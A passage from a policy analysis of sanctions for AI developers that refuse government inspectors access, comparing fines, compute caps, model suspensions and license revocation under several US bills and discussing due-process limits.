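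| California and New York laws | Missing or false reports; no duty to admit inspectors | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | One payment | The attorney general must sue |
| FRONTIER Act: access | Refusing the verifier | Up to $1 million a day per violation, and a court order | Until the developer complies | The attorney general must sue |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or restriction of a model | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Federal court in Washington, once the order is final |
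| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control or another listed incident | Measures up to a shutdown | No stated limit | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Hawley's bill | Refusing code, data or weights | No deployment, and at least $1 million a day | Until the developer complies | No special provision |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Violating the bans or pauses | "Corporate death penalty"; up to 20 years in prison for individuals | Permanent for companies | Criminal trial for individuals; unspecified for companies |
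| Senate draft | A model that officials judge unsafe | Blocked release | Unknown | Federal court |

### One refusal, step by step

Suppose a law combined these sanctions into an enforcement pyramid, with revocation at the top. A developer refuses to show inspectors how it uses its newest model internally, and letting them see this would cost it $2 billion. The regulator adds another sanction whenever the last one fails. The dates and amounts below are invented, except the fine, which is the maximum for one violation under the FRONTIER Act.

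| Sanction | Starts on | Added loss per day | Is it in a law or bill? | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily fine | Day 1 | $1 million | Yes, in the FRONTIER Act and Hawley's bill | No, though the refusal it punishes may concern internal use |
| Withheld approval for the next release | Day 31 | $10 million | Hawley's bill would have a similar effect | No |
| Cap on training compute | Day 91 | $20 million | Not for refusing access | Partly |
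| Suspension of one model | Day 151 | $50 million | Only for dangerous models or certain incidents | Yes, if the order covers it |
| Revocation | Day 241 | Nearly the whole business | No, though the Sanders and Casar charter could allow it | Yes, if the license covers it |

The fine alone would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to add up to the cost of access. A daily fine that doubled every week would reach that total on day 57, but none of these laws or bills provides for one, and courts might strike it down as excessive before it reached hundreds of millions of dollars a day.

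Withholding approval makes the dispute much more expensive for the developer, which has lost $690 million by the end of day 90. Its customers have lost nothing they already had. But the developer can still use the unreleased model internally, so it keeps some of the model's value while it holds out.

After the regulator caps training, the developer's total losses pass $2 billion on day 133, more than two weeks before any model is suspended. They reach $2.55 billion by day 150 and $9.84 billion by day 240. A developer that expects to give in eventually should therefore do so at once, because if it waits, it will suffer the sanctions and still have to open its files. Even if it saw only a one-in-four chance that the regulator would follow through to day 240, its expected loss would be about $2.5 billion, more than access would cost.

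The regulator in this example may never need to revoke the license. Its threat depends mainly on withheld approval, the compute cap and the suspension. American bills provide few such measures against a company that refuses access. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could start with a fine, but would then have to wait for a court order or an emergency before going further.

### How a cap on training compute would work

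A compute cap limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train models. The Kill Switch Act mentions throttling a model's computing power as one possible response to a credible risk. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could restrict a model's development, perhaps by capping its training. Neither bill would let officials use these measures merely because a developer refused access.

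Developers near the legal thresholds already have a reason to count operations. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. Under a cap of 10²⁵ operations a month, the same training would take ten months.

A cap on training that exempted the computing power used to answer customers' requests would spare existing customers, as Wells Fargo's asset cap spared depositors. The developer could reduce its loss by using idle training chips to serve more customers.

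The exemption would be hard to police. In reinforcement learning, a training method where a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, chips spend much of their time generating answers, so training can look like ordinary use. A cap on training also wouldn't stop employees from using an existing model for research. To restrict that research, the regulator would have to limit all computing that doesn't serve outside customers. It would also have to lower the limit as developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

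A more basic problem with enforcement is that the regulator would need to see the developer's systems to check the cap, and it would be imposing the cap because the developer won't let inspectors see them. The regulator could get much of the information about Anthropic from Amazon, Google and other suppliers of computing power. But Google runs its own data centers, so the regulator would need to have meters on the chips or an inspector in the building before any dispute began.

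### Speed and due process

A slow sanction may come too late to be useful. Leading developers release new models every few months, so a year-long lawsuit could end after the model that inspectors wanted to examine had been replaced. Meanwhile, the developer would keep selling that model and train a successor.

Emergency powers are quicker because they limit review. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could take effect immediately. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have another 30 days to hold it and decide. No court could block the order until a final one replaced it, except in a constitutional challenge to the law itself. A developer could lose a model for about six weeks before a judge considered the evidence, which is longer than the 18-day suspension of Fable 5.

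The AI Kill Switch Act gives a developer even less protection within the agency. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Department of Homeland Security to reconsider, and if the department didn't respond within five days, the request would count as denied. The developer could then go to a federal appeals court, but the order would stay in force during the appeal, and it would have no end date. The FRONTIER Act at least requires the secretary to specify what would end an order, decide within 14 days whether to lift it if the developer asks, and produce new findings every 90 days.

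These limits matter because officials can use sanctions for political ends. Judge Rita Lin found that one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic was retaliation for the company's views. An administration could abuse access powers in a similar way, by demanding a critic's internal messages in the name of safety and searching them for something embarrassing. Developers who feared this would have a respectable reason to resist inspectors, and courts might sympathize.

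A sanction can also be less reliable if the law provides no hearing before the penalty starts. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished hotel owners for refusing to show police their guest records on demand, because the owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. Under Hawley's bill, a developer that withholds its weights would likewise start to owe $1 million a day without any such review. A court might interpret the bill as requiring one, but the developer could spend months arguing about that.

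Developers could also challenge how a regulator imposes fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks fines for fraud, the accused is entitled to a jury. A developer could cite that ruling against the Kill Switch Act, which lets the department impose fines after its own hearing. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by having the attorney general go to court, which takes longer.

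A refusal to open files is usually less urgent than a dangerous model, so a regulator can wait for a short hearing as long as nobody destroys the evidence. A law could require the developer to preserve the disputed records from the first day and give sealed copies to a judge within a week. The judge would have two more weeks to rule on what inspectors may see. If the developer still refused, it could not release another model until it complied, a sanction the regulator could realistically impose within a month.
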